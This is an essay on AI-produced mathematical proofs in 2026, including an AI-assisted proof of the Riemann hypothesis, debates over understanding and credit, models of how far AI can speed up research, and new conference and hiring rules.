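Weatherall and Wolfson placed more weight on definitions than on proofs, because mathematicians decide what is worth studying when they choose definitions. They doubted that AI could take over this work in the right way. Alpöge wrote of the December results that the key was finding "the right definition", after which everything was ready. If the proofs support his account, it will matter a good deal whether the definition came from him, his colleague or Claude, which he hasn't said.

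### Using a theorem without knowing why it holds

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that mathematics exists to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He was answering colleagues who wanted to keep certain problems off limits to AI. He compares them to hypothetical cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but prefer to run the experiments themselves for deeper understanding. If mathematical problems matter to the public, refusing a faster way to solve them works against the public good, and if they don't, mathematicians have to explain why anybody pays them to work on the problems.

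Some theorems, like some cures, are useful to people who don't understand them. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number n is prime, which does a short calculation with each of the trial numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on. A prime passes every time. If n isn't prime, it will fail for some trial number, but nobody could prove that this always happens early without assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, some trial number below 2(log n)² is enough. For a number with 100 digits, this means at most about 106,000 trials. Since November, someone who has never heard of the zeta function can run Miller's test this way and rely on the answer. The practical gain is small, because a slower test that needs no hypothesis has existed since 2002, but people can use the theorem without anybody understanding it.

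The value of a bare answer also depends on what experts expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the hundreds of theorems that Yates mentions, but most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so the proof changed few people's expectations. Number theorists would have learned more from understanding why the hypothesis holds. Most experts also believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but it was false, so the answer would have been news even if the proof had been unreadable.

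Juhász's argument applies better to some AI proofs than to others. He writes that when an AI system produces a proof that people can both check and read, they can study its techniques and generalize them. When the Riemann proof came out, people could check it but not read it. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper ones, as they always have, but faster. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann result after nine days fits this, though Axiom itself builds AI for mathematics.

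### The first proof and the right proof

Tao tries to explain why this question rarely came up before. Mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories, training students and making something beautiful. These used to go together, because solving a hard problem usually meant inventing a technique that other researchers then took up, taught to students and found uses for. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress on the other goals. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. AI companies have strong reasons to aim for solved problems, and their systems can now solve them without producing most of the other benefits.

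Tao arrives at his list of stages between an open problem and the textbooks by trying to state what mathematicians want from problem solving. Aiming only to solve as many problems as possible would produce many wrong solutions. Verified proofs may still be incomprehensible, and even a clearly explained result achieves little until other mathematicians use it in their own work. Tao considers the last stage, when a result enters the textbooks with its right proof instead of its first one, the slowest and most valuable. He points out that AI systems owe their success to this stage, because they learned from theories that people had spent centuries refining.

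Tao concludes that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for exposition, refereeing and putting results into definitive form. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that nobody should publish a result unless the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified." Alpöge's release in November would probably have failed this test, since he admitted he had little mastery of some later stages of the proof. But if he had waited until he could give the talk, Rubinstein, Sernau and the others would have had nothing to work on. The rule makes more sense for journals than for the first release of a proof.

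Clear writing can also hide which steps of a proof are hard. A human author who struggled with a step tends to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI systems can remove these traces and make the hard steps look routine. Tao shows a page by the analyst Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Tao learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This is one man's experience, and many other readers presumably gave up on Bourgain, but it suggests that a text can be pleasant to read and still teach little.

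### Whose understanding counts

Juhász wants people to learn from AI proofs, and Tao accepts that a verified proof is progress, though incomplete. The harder dispute is about who has to make sense of the proofs. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) opposes any use of AI in mathematics and thinks people can't count on this work being left to them, because AI can do it too. His example is the Jacobian conjecture. It said that, under certain conditions, if a polynomial map from a space to itself can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Claude Fable found a counterexample in July 2026. The counterexample is easy to check, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao posted an explanation on his blog and disclosed that he had got it from AI.

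Weinreich compares this to a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The beginner may beat one of them, but has only relayed moves. The comparison is unfair to anyone who learns something along the way, as students do from textbooks they didn't write. By a useful definition in Fortune (2026), people understand a result when they know it well enough to work it out again from its main idea. A beginner who relays chess moves can't do that, but Tao may well be able to.

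Weinreich also argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves, so they lose something essential when AI writes the papers. This seems right, but it doesn't require a ban. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer recommends rewriting AI-assisted arguments in one's own words, tracing their sources and trying hard to break them.

AI agents may also be able to reuse results without people. On the website ProofAtlas, agents pursue proofs in parallel, challenge one another and record both their failures and their successes so that other agents can continue the work. One of their results concerns the Collatz problem, which takes any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 5, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The agents proved that at least a fixed fraction of all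 starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × log n steps. If agents can keep extending one another's theorems like this, the number of proven theorems will keep growing even if people don't understand the new ones. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether knowledge that only machines can use is worth having, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

Part of the dispute can be tested, though. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to this function. Someone who understands why the theorem is true should be able to identify that step and explain why it fails. The proof probably uses a sum over primes, and this function has no comparable link to the primes. An examiner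 could ask where and why the proof fails for less familiar functions, and compare the answers of people who learned the proof from an AI-written guide with those of people who learned it from Thorne.

New results are a better test of understanding, but they take longer to appear. Wiles's proof was published six years before mathematicians built on it to prove the full modularity conjecture. If number theorists use the method behind the Riemann proof to prove theorems that nobody had thought to give an AI system, they will have digested it in Tao's sense. If AI agents produce every extension and people only announce them, Weinreich's comparison to a chess beginner will seem fair.

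A similar experiment could show whether machines, too, need proofs to be digested. A laboratory could give one group of agents the original 17 million lines and another the 300,000-line edition meant for reading, then ask both to extend the result in the same way. If the second group did much better, finding a more readable proof would be worth the effort even to people who care only about how many theorems get proved.

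## What this implies for automating research

Research organizations now use AI to speed up many kinds of work, including research on AI itself. How much they can gain depends on what has been limiting research. If the limit is rare insight, AI that supplies it should transform research quickly. If research moves only as fast as a community can choose problems, check answers and absorb them, faster proving will mostly leave more proofs waiting to be checked and absorbed. AI agents might also form a community of their own, a possibility that did not arise for either account while all researchers were human.

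### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at least ten times as fast as a person. He expected this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

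Even Amodei's optimistic forecast is that millions of very fast AI geniuses would speed biology up only about tenfold. He attributed this limit to the time experiments take, data that don't exist yet, and how slowly people and institutions change.

In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that an AI that merely equaled a good mathematician would be more powerful than the mathematician, and Tao agreed. A company with enough computers could make a million copies of the AI and have each spend a hundred years on a different problem, which nobody can do with Tao.

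In 2026 a general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one go, Claude found the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, and OpenAI's October release made progress on 372 problems. Machines now sometimes supply the kind of step that specialists used to wait years for. It is less clear whether the rest of mathematics will speed up too.

### The queue at the next stage

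In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", published in November 2017, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people would design a smarter one, which would design a still smarter one, faster and faster. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that a brain is one piece of a system that includes its surroundings, other people and culture, and that people store most of their intelligence outside their brains, in civilization. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

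The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) presents the game of Go as the best counterexample to Chollet's argument. People had stored their knowledge of Go in old games and in masters who taught children, much as Chollet described. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and became far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. The reply adds that human civilization must also have taught itself, since it didn't learn from aliens.

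The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can learn from millions of games without a person judging the results. Lean can similarly check whether a proof is correct, but few other kinds of research have a comparable automatic check.

Events since then have supported Chollet on one point and gone against him on another. The queue did move. OpenAI published 722 papers in a day, Lean had checked the main results of fewer than half, and nobody had yet read most of the others. But machines then started working through the queue too. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's 940-page draft, which Conrad had been reading for months, into Lean within ten days of its release. In that time they also found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. By comparison,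 Katz needed two months of daily questions in 1993 to find one gap in Wiles's proof.

AI is also doing some of the explaining. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account of the Riemann proof. The account specifies exactly which steps it takes on trust. According to McBurnett, Tao thinks AI has a mixed record on exposition because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones.

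Choosing what to work on may be the part of research that AI changes most slowly. Hadari and Koberda repeat a common complaint about the October release, "Where are the conjectures?" The release added many accepted statements to mathematics, but few new questions, concepts or standards. However, OpenAI had asked its model to solve problems, so the release is weak evidence about whether the model could have posed good ones. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it chose a more modest question for itself and answered that.

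### Breadth, depth and the industrial era

In October 2026, a month before the Riemann proof, Tao gave an interview called "No More Heroes" to the YouTube channel Numberphile. According to McBurnett, Tao said that mathematics was moving from a heroic age, when someone like Wiles could work alone on one problem for seven years, to an industrial age of large-scale work. McBurnett adds that physics and biology made this change generations ago, citing particle experiments with thousands of authors and the Human Genome Project.

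Tao had told Patel in March that AI is good at breadth and human experts at depth. He compared the AI tools of the time to machines that can jump two meters in the air, in the dark, among cliffs of unknown height. The machines reach the top of every low wall, including some that people had missed, but they can't climb partway, hold on and start again from there. AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of some 1,100 problems posed by Erdős, then stalled. In systematic tests they solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems they tried, and companies advertised the successes.

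The results since then have changed this picture a good deal:

- The success rate is higher. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its 4,000 problems in October and fully solved about 6%. These were different problems from Tao's, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.
- The systems can now make partial progress, as Claude did in August and OpenAI in October with their bounds on the zeros of the zeta function.
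- They can build on earlier results. OpenAI's agents used their solution for the Euler equations to attack Navier–Stokes, and the Fermat agents assembled a proof from thousands of pieces.
- Depth is no longer a safe human advantage. Claude did much of the later work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Tao's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were better. He doubted that one prompt to a machine would settle it, but could imagine clever people solving it with extremely powerful AI tools, which is close to what happened. He also wasn't very worried about an incomprehensible proof, because people and other AIs could analyze it afterward, as they were doing within days.

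"Industrial" describes some of this work better than the rest. The October release was large, but most of its results each came from a single agent working alone on one problem. The Fermat project had a factory's division of labor. As far as anyone has described it, the Riemann proof had neither the scale nor the division of labor, and its central human figure was a mathematician who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student.

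Tao also expects scale to make mathematics more experimental. Mathematicians have opinions about which of two methods works better, but they hardly ever try both on a thousand problems and count how many each solves. He thinks AI will make this easy, and that people should assemble very broad classes of problems for it, in addition to the few deep ones they care about most.

### What a hundred copies add

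Economists use the duplication exponent, often written λ, to describe how much extra researchers add. If N researchers work on something, their output grows in proportion to

N^λ

With an exponent of 1, a hundred copies of a model produce 100 times as much as one. With 0.5 they produce 10 times as much, and with 0 the extra 99 add nothing.

The exponent depends on whether the copies have different things to do. OpenAI gave each agent its own problem, so the agents could hardly interfere with one another, and the exponent for the release as a whole was probably close to 1. The same goes for the easy 99% of the 22 million questions in the Equational Theories Project. But if a proof needs one long chain of steps that the copies can't divide among themselves, the exponent is close to 0.

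Several agents trying to have the same idea fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model can think of 20 approaches to a hard problem, and each copy picks one at random. Ten copies will try about 8 different approaches, a hundred will try nearly all 20, and a thousand can't try more than 20. The exponent that matches these numbers is 0.9 for ten copies, 0.65 for a hundred and 0.43 for a thousand. So a given problem may not have a single exponent, because the exponent falls as the copies run out of new approaches.

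Good organization can raise the exponent that relates the number of agents to the work they do. If there are 20 approaches to try, 20 copies that keep a shared list of what they have tried will cover all of them, while 20 that choose at random will cover about 13. The shared graph in the Fermat project served this purpose imperfectly, since about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one in another file. If fifty agents wasted two-fifths of their effort, they would do the work of thirty, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.87. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the repeated statements were mostly short.

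The data on human mathematicians don't give a usable estimate of the exponent. The arrival of the Soviet émigrés barely raised total output in the United States, which suggests an exponent near zero. But this was partly because of a shortage of jobs, a limit that doesn't apply to a company buying more computers.

### What a bottleneck does to the total

Even if extra copies add a great deal, they may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a share b of a project can't go any faster and AI makes the rest s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

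1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If b is 40%, the gain can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times, however many geniuses join.

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When the fixed share is large, the duplication exponent hardly matters. Ten thousand copies would make the rest of the project 10,000 times as fast at an exponent of 1, and 100 times as fast at 0.5. With a fixed share of 40%, the whole project would be about 2.5 times as fast in either case. With a fixed share of 1%, it would be 99 times as fast at an exponent of 1 and 50 times as fast at 0.5.

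The famous proofs give a rough idea of how large the fixed share is in mathematics. For each one, the table shows how long the proof took to find, how long the finished proof took to gain general acceptance, and what instant proving would have saved.

| Proof | Finding it | Acceptance | Most the whole could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | About 8 years | About 7 months, to publication | 15 times |
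| Perelman, Poincaré conjecture | At most 7½ years | About 3¾ years, to the full written accounts | 3 times |
| Alpöge and Claude, Riemann hypothesis | 41 days | 5 days, to the joint statement on the Lean check | 9 times |

These estimates favor the individualist. Nobody knows when Perelman started, and if he spent less than the whole period after his return to Russia on the proof, the gain would be less than threefold. Wiles's eight years include the sixteen months after his announcement, which he spent mostly on a gap that other people had found while checking the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the count stops when computers verified the proof, but mathematicians were still working out what it meant in December. If the work ends only when a result reaches the textbooks, the fixed share is much larger in all three cases, unless AI speeds up that last stage too.

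OpenAI's figures on its own staff allow a similar calculation for AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and handing them over took no time, a success rate of 23% would make the researcher at most 1.3 times as fast, and 46% at most 1.85 times. Another 23 points would raise the limit to 3.2 times, and 23 more to 12.5. Steady gains in the agents' success rate would therefore raise the limit slowly at first and then very quickly.

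The real gain is harder to work out. Researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, failed attempts take time to sort out, and some of a researcher's work takes much longer than four hours. But researchers can also run many agents at once, on experiments they would never have had time for, and a calculation based on time saved leaves that out. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

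### Agents as a community

The bottleneck argument depends on people continuing to do the slow stages. If agents can also choose the problems, referee the proofs and explain them to one another, the fixed share of the work could shrink toward zero.

A field experiment from 2025 suggests that AI can already stand in for a colleague in some kinds of work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas for the company, with or without an AI model. They worked either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical people tended to propose technical solutions and commercial people commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best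 proposals, so the second person still added something. The exercises were short and used models from 2024, and a good product idea needs much less depth than a theorem. But the unit distance proof shows the same effect, since one model supplied both the geometry and the number theory.

In November 2026, Hadari and Koberda took the idea of an AI community much further. They proposed building many such communities, perhaps a thousand, isolated from one another and each with more computing capacity than all human mathematicians together. The communities would have different training data, goals, rules of reasoning and standards of proof. Each would develop its own mathematics, and people would compare the results. If something like group theory kept appearing in communities that started very differently, that would suggest it is more than a habit of human thought. Hadari and Koberda call such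 a concept a "conceptual attractor."

They want to learn how far mathematics could have turned out differently, not simply to get more theorems. They suggest starting small, with three communities of agents that study finite graphs (dots joined by lines). The first must record its examples and conjectures, the second may do so, and the third only searches for proofs. This would also be a fair test of the communal account, because it would show whether keeping track of half-formed ideas helps agents find theorems or only makes them look more like mathematicians.

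Agents that share everything waste less effort, but they may all end up thinking alike. The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart, which was wasteful in many ways but also led them to different discoveries. A laboratory that wants many different ideas might benefit from keeping some of its groups of agents apart and letting them share ideas only occasionally. OpenAI did something like this in September, when staff passed the best ideas between separate groups working on Navier–Stokes.

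Hadari and Koberda acknowledge three difficulties. The communities would inherit human habits from their designers and training data, so a concept might recur only because all of them had learned it from humans. A familiar concept could also appear in a form that nobody recognizes. The large version would also use an enormous amount of computing.

Nobody has yet shown that a group of agents can run a field of research by itself for years. The agents of 2026 worked for hours or days toward goals that people had set. MIRI's reply to Chollet treats the distinction between one mind and many as unimportant, since a hundred agents acting toward a common goal look the same from outside as one. That may be right for forecasting, but the distinction matters to people designing such a system, because the Fermat agents failed with one way of organizing themselves and succeeded with another.

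### How far mathematics stands for other research

Mathematics is probably the easiest kind of research to automate, because software can check proofs and the work needs no laboratory. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, the logician Ali Enayat (2026) writes that first-rate work in pure mathematics has usually depended more on long stretches of quiet time than on many graduate students or expensive equipment. An AI agent can work without interruption for as long as someone pays to run it.

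In other sciences, the evidence may not exist yet. Tao told Patel how Kepler found his third law, which Newton later used. Kepler had data on only six planets, and he relied on Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before them. Johann Bode later fitted a different formula to the planets' distances. It correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres before astronomers found them, but failed badly for Neptune. Kepler's law was right and Bode's was a fluke, but nobody could have told them apart by thinking harder about six planets. A correct theory can even look worse at first, as when Copernicus's model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old one.

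Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a recent test of what happens when AI removes one bottleneck. It predicts the shapes of proteins, each of which used to take months or years of laboratory work to determine. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and early-stage drug development had not yet turned to the newly predicted proteins. If the increase is treated as a speedup, the formula implies that 71% to 87% of the work can't go faster. This is a loose comparison, because the amount of research on a protein is not the same as the speed of research, and drug developers may need more time.

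The largest study of AI in science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), used a language model to identify the research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers. It covers physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, but not mathematics, according to Physics World. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. It also reports that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63% and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.

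The figures for individuals probably overstate what AI does for a scientist, because ambitious people in well-funded laboratories may be quicker to adopt it. It is harder to explain the narrowing this way. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists toward subjects that already have plenty of data, which would worry anyone who holds the communal view. Still, a 4.63% loss of range is small, and most of the papers, which go back to 1980, are older than today's agents. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold had the opposite effect, moving biologists toward proteins that few people had studied. The direction may depend on whether a tool fills in missing data or needs a lot of data to work.

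*AI won't fix a broken system*, by Tim Requarth, cites an analysis that compares putting AI into science with widening a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. This is Chollet's argument again, and for now it seems right for much of biology and medicine, where AI can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

AI research falls somewhere in between. A laboratory can often find out within days whether a change to a training method improves the model, but each test uses expensive computing. Udinmwen reports success rates from OpenAI of 79% for checking on training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

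METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. It also gave AI agents more than $10,000 to spend on the problem. Their "expenditure horizon", METR's measure of how far such spending goes compared with human effort, was between $0 and $3,000. So in July 2026, agents added little on a problem that had a clear score and that skilled people had already worked on extensively. The test was preliminary, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were both improving rapidly and becoming harder to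 measure.

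## Credit, hiring and training when machines prove theorems

Universities use theorems to decide which mathematicians to hire because few departments have anyone who can judge a specialist's ideas in detail. A theorem has a named author and a date, and other specialists have checked it. Until recently, a department could also infer that the author understood the proof, but a person can now publish a correct proof of a hard theorem without understanding it.

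### How theorems came to make careers

Newton got his Cambridge chair on the recommendation of Barrow, who had read *De analysi*. A good theorem could also persuade strangers, as those in Ramanujan's letters persuaded Hardy, and outsiders have hardly any other way to show such ability.

If a theorem can make a career, it matters who proved it first, which helps to explain the fights over credit for the calculus and for Perelman's proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists among the values to preserve that specific authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. The field's standards of merit depend on this.

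Administrators began counting papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." He has seen students and young professors publish far more, often with just enough in each paper to get it accepted. When he was a department chair, he asked applicants to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone read it every time.

The system had problems before AI, but easily produced proofs make them much worse. Lemire thinks, in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026), that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics PhD thesis in a few weeks. That is one computer scientist's opinion, but the number of papers has gone up. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv, which covers many sciences besides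 mathematics, received 42,000 new papers in October. Fortnow asks whether committees will end up rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models.

### Who signs a proof that a machine found

The large AI companies assign authorship differently, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, compared their practices in November 2026. OpenAI has put no human names on its results since the unit distance counterexample in May. It signed the ten results of August, the bulk release of October 6 and three more papers on October 26 "OpenAI". A spokesperson said of one of them that "the paper is the result of work from everyone at OpenAI." Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still follows the usual practice of naming human authors, and in October dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* alongside their academic co-authors.

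The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026 after a conference in the Netherlands, rejects the first two answers. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names. It calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people and not pass to automated systems. Gowers objected that this doesn't fit the unit distance result. He wrote that OpenAI's model used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but that nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he thought nobody should.

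David Holmes, one of the drafters, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had always combined several roles, and that "An LLM cannot fulfill all these roles." The table lists the roles he named, with a guess at who could fill each one when a machine does much of the work.

| Role of an author | Who could fill it |
|---|---|
| Having the idea | A person, an AI model or both |
| Writing the text | Either, and often the model |
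| Taking responsibility, and being embarrassed by a mistake | A person, or a company with a reputation to lose |
| Answering further questions | Anyone who has studied the proof, and to some extent the model |
| Having one's ability judged by the result | A person, as far as hiring is concerned |

Alpöge and Claude shared the ideas behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, other people did much of the explaining, and it is hard to judge Alpöge's ability from the result.

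Holmes's list suggests that the declaration has a stronger case for holding people responsible for proofs than for giving credit only to people. A person can take responsibility for a proof that a machine found by checking it and agreeing to answer for it, but that doesn't make the ideas theirs, so a rule that only people may receive credit leaves some theorems with no one to credit. The drafters would credit the earlier mathematicians whose work the model used, and they ask authors to make an active effort to find them. In a reply called *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman, who sees proven mathematics as the product of all humanity, worries that this puts credit for individuals ahead of progress in the field. But finding the sources also shows readers where the ideas came from, which they need to learn the subject, so it is worth doing even for someone who cares nothing about credit.

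### What authors disclose

The declaration also asks authors to disclose the tools they use, and more now do. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% of all new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, about a quarter of those that mentioned it. By late November, Quanta Magazine put the share disclosing AI at about half.

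Actual use is probably higher still. Johannes Schmitt, another of the declaration's drafters, described people who publish long technical manuscripts outside their own area that show the usual signs of bad AI writing but don't mention AI. Disclosure has also risen both because more mathematicians use AI and because more of those who do are willing to admit it.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. His own is a good example. He reports using a named model to find examples and legal precedents, to remind him of words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography. Fortnow expects that once committees use such statements to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters used to be a partial check, but he says many now seem to be AI-generated.

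Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving no credit for whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and giving credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. This doesn't depend on authors' honesty, but it would be difficult to apply fairly. A committee would have to run the tools on the paper's problem, and the finished theorem is a large hint. For example, anyone who has read the unit distance theorem knows to look for a counterexample. The tools also keep improving, so a proof that no machine could have found in April might earn its author no credit in December, unless committees agreed to test papers with the tools available when the author wrote them.

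### New rules for conferences, preprints and jobs

Theoretical computer scientists changed their rules sooner than most, because they publish mainly through conferences that have to choose among papers within a few months. One of the leading conferences is the Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member program committee describes the main problem as authors who solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area, and who then can't answer basic questions at the conference. The committee calls its new rules experiments:

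- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors submit under their own names, and the organizers post every paper publicly. All authors must be human and responsible for the contents.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose any substantial use.

Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five papers per person. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list, STOC 2027 Submissions, shows 1,665. There might have been even more without the limit, but it only restricts people who would have submitted more than five. It doesn't stop hundreds of people who used to submit one paper from submitting two, or newcomers from submitting their first.

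The videos put into practice Tao's suggestion that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear talk on it, and they test an author's understanding in a way that a paper no longer can. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presenter must be a visible author, not an AI-generated one, and reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. If every video is at least 20 minutes long, watching them all once would take at least 555 hours, or a feasible five to six hours per committee member. But reviewers don't have to watch any, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. An author could rehearse an AI-scripted talk and still be unable to explain the result at a blackboard.

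In a statement that Fortnow quotes, a group of theory faculty proposes that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, and check much more thoroughly than before that the candidate understands them. This could mean a "chalk talk" or longer interviews with more mathematics. Candidates could still submit any number of earlier works, which helps people who built up a record before July 2026 but not students who are just starting.

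Some hiring committees and funders already judge people on a few papers. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has sat on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. German and Dutch research funders also look at a small number. Under a three-paper rule, an applicant's fourth-best paper doesn't count, so applicants have a reason to spend longer on each paper. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants committees to state in this year's job listings which kinds of work they expect to stay valuable. Students need this information most, because they are choosing what to do for the next four years.

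Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, does not referee papers but requires a person to take responsibility for each one, usually under the words "Contributed by". The contributor must also disclose how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. Papers carry labels such as "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". This separates Holmes's roles more clearly than an ordinary list of authors, although readers must trust the contributor to label the paper accurately.

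### Giving up ownership

In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that better rules won't be enough. They write that AI can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour. They want the profession to leave its "ownership culture", which centers on priority and publication records, and to value people for deep understanding, judgment, vision and communication. Hiring committees would judge candidates through sustained mathematical contact, such as talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work, rather than by papers alone. Etingof and Gerovitch also outline a research lab where people think together, use AI carefully and check its output.

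Fear of losing priority has already done some damage by pushing Masullo's unfinished draft into public view. But theorems have one great advantage over sustained contact as a way to judge mathematicians, because a stranger can send one by post. Committees that rely on talks and joint work will mostly see people who are already at good universities or have supervisors the committee knows, and Ramanujan in Madras had neither advantage. A department could stay open to outsiders by reading the papers they send and inviting anyone with a remarkable one to explain it.

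Etingof and Gerovitch also give reasons to expect that mathematicians will still have jobs. People will have to choose questions, teach, and explain mathematics, and universities generally can't spend mathematics endowments on anything else. They add that mathematics PhDs who leave universities have always found good work because of their analytical skills. This last reason is the weakest, because employers outside universities can buy the same AI.

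### Losing the practice and the training

Some mathematicians' main objection is that machines are taking away the activity itself, which no reform of hiring would address. In September, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Ken Ono, who had left his university for Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 people at Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told the students "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist". They were angry and kept interrupting him with questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that twenty-five Fields Medalists warned in September of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. Other mathematicians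 founded an Association for Human Mathematics the same month, and Liu says it aims to protect mathematics as a human endeavor.

People can keep proving theorems for pleasure, as they still play chess although computers beat them. But few people earn a living from chess, while universities pay thousands of mathematicians partly because someone needs the theorems. Aaronson's remark is about being needed, and proving theorems as a hobby can't restore that.

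The objection about training is more practical. Students become mathematicians by working for years on problems that are hard for them but possible, and these small and medium-sized problems are the ones AI solves most reliably. Ravi Ramakrishna, for example, proved a piece of theory for Wiles as a student and later did some of the work behind the unit distance result. A supervisor today could get that first piece much sooner from an agent, but the student would then not develop into a mathematician who could do the later work.

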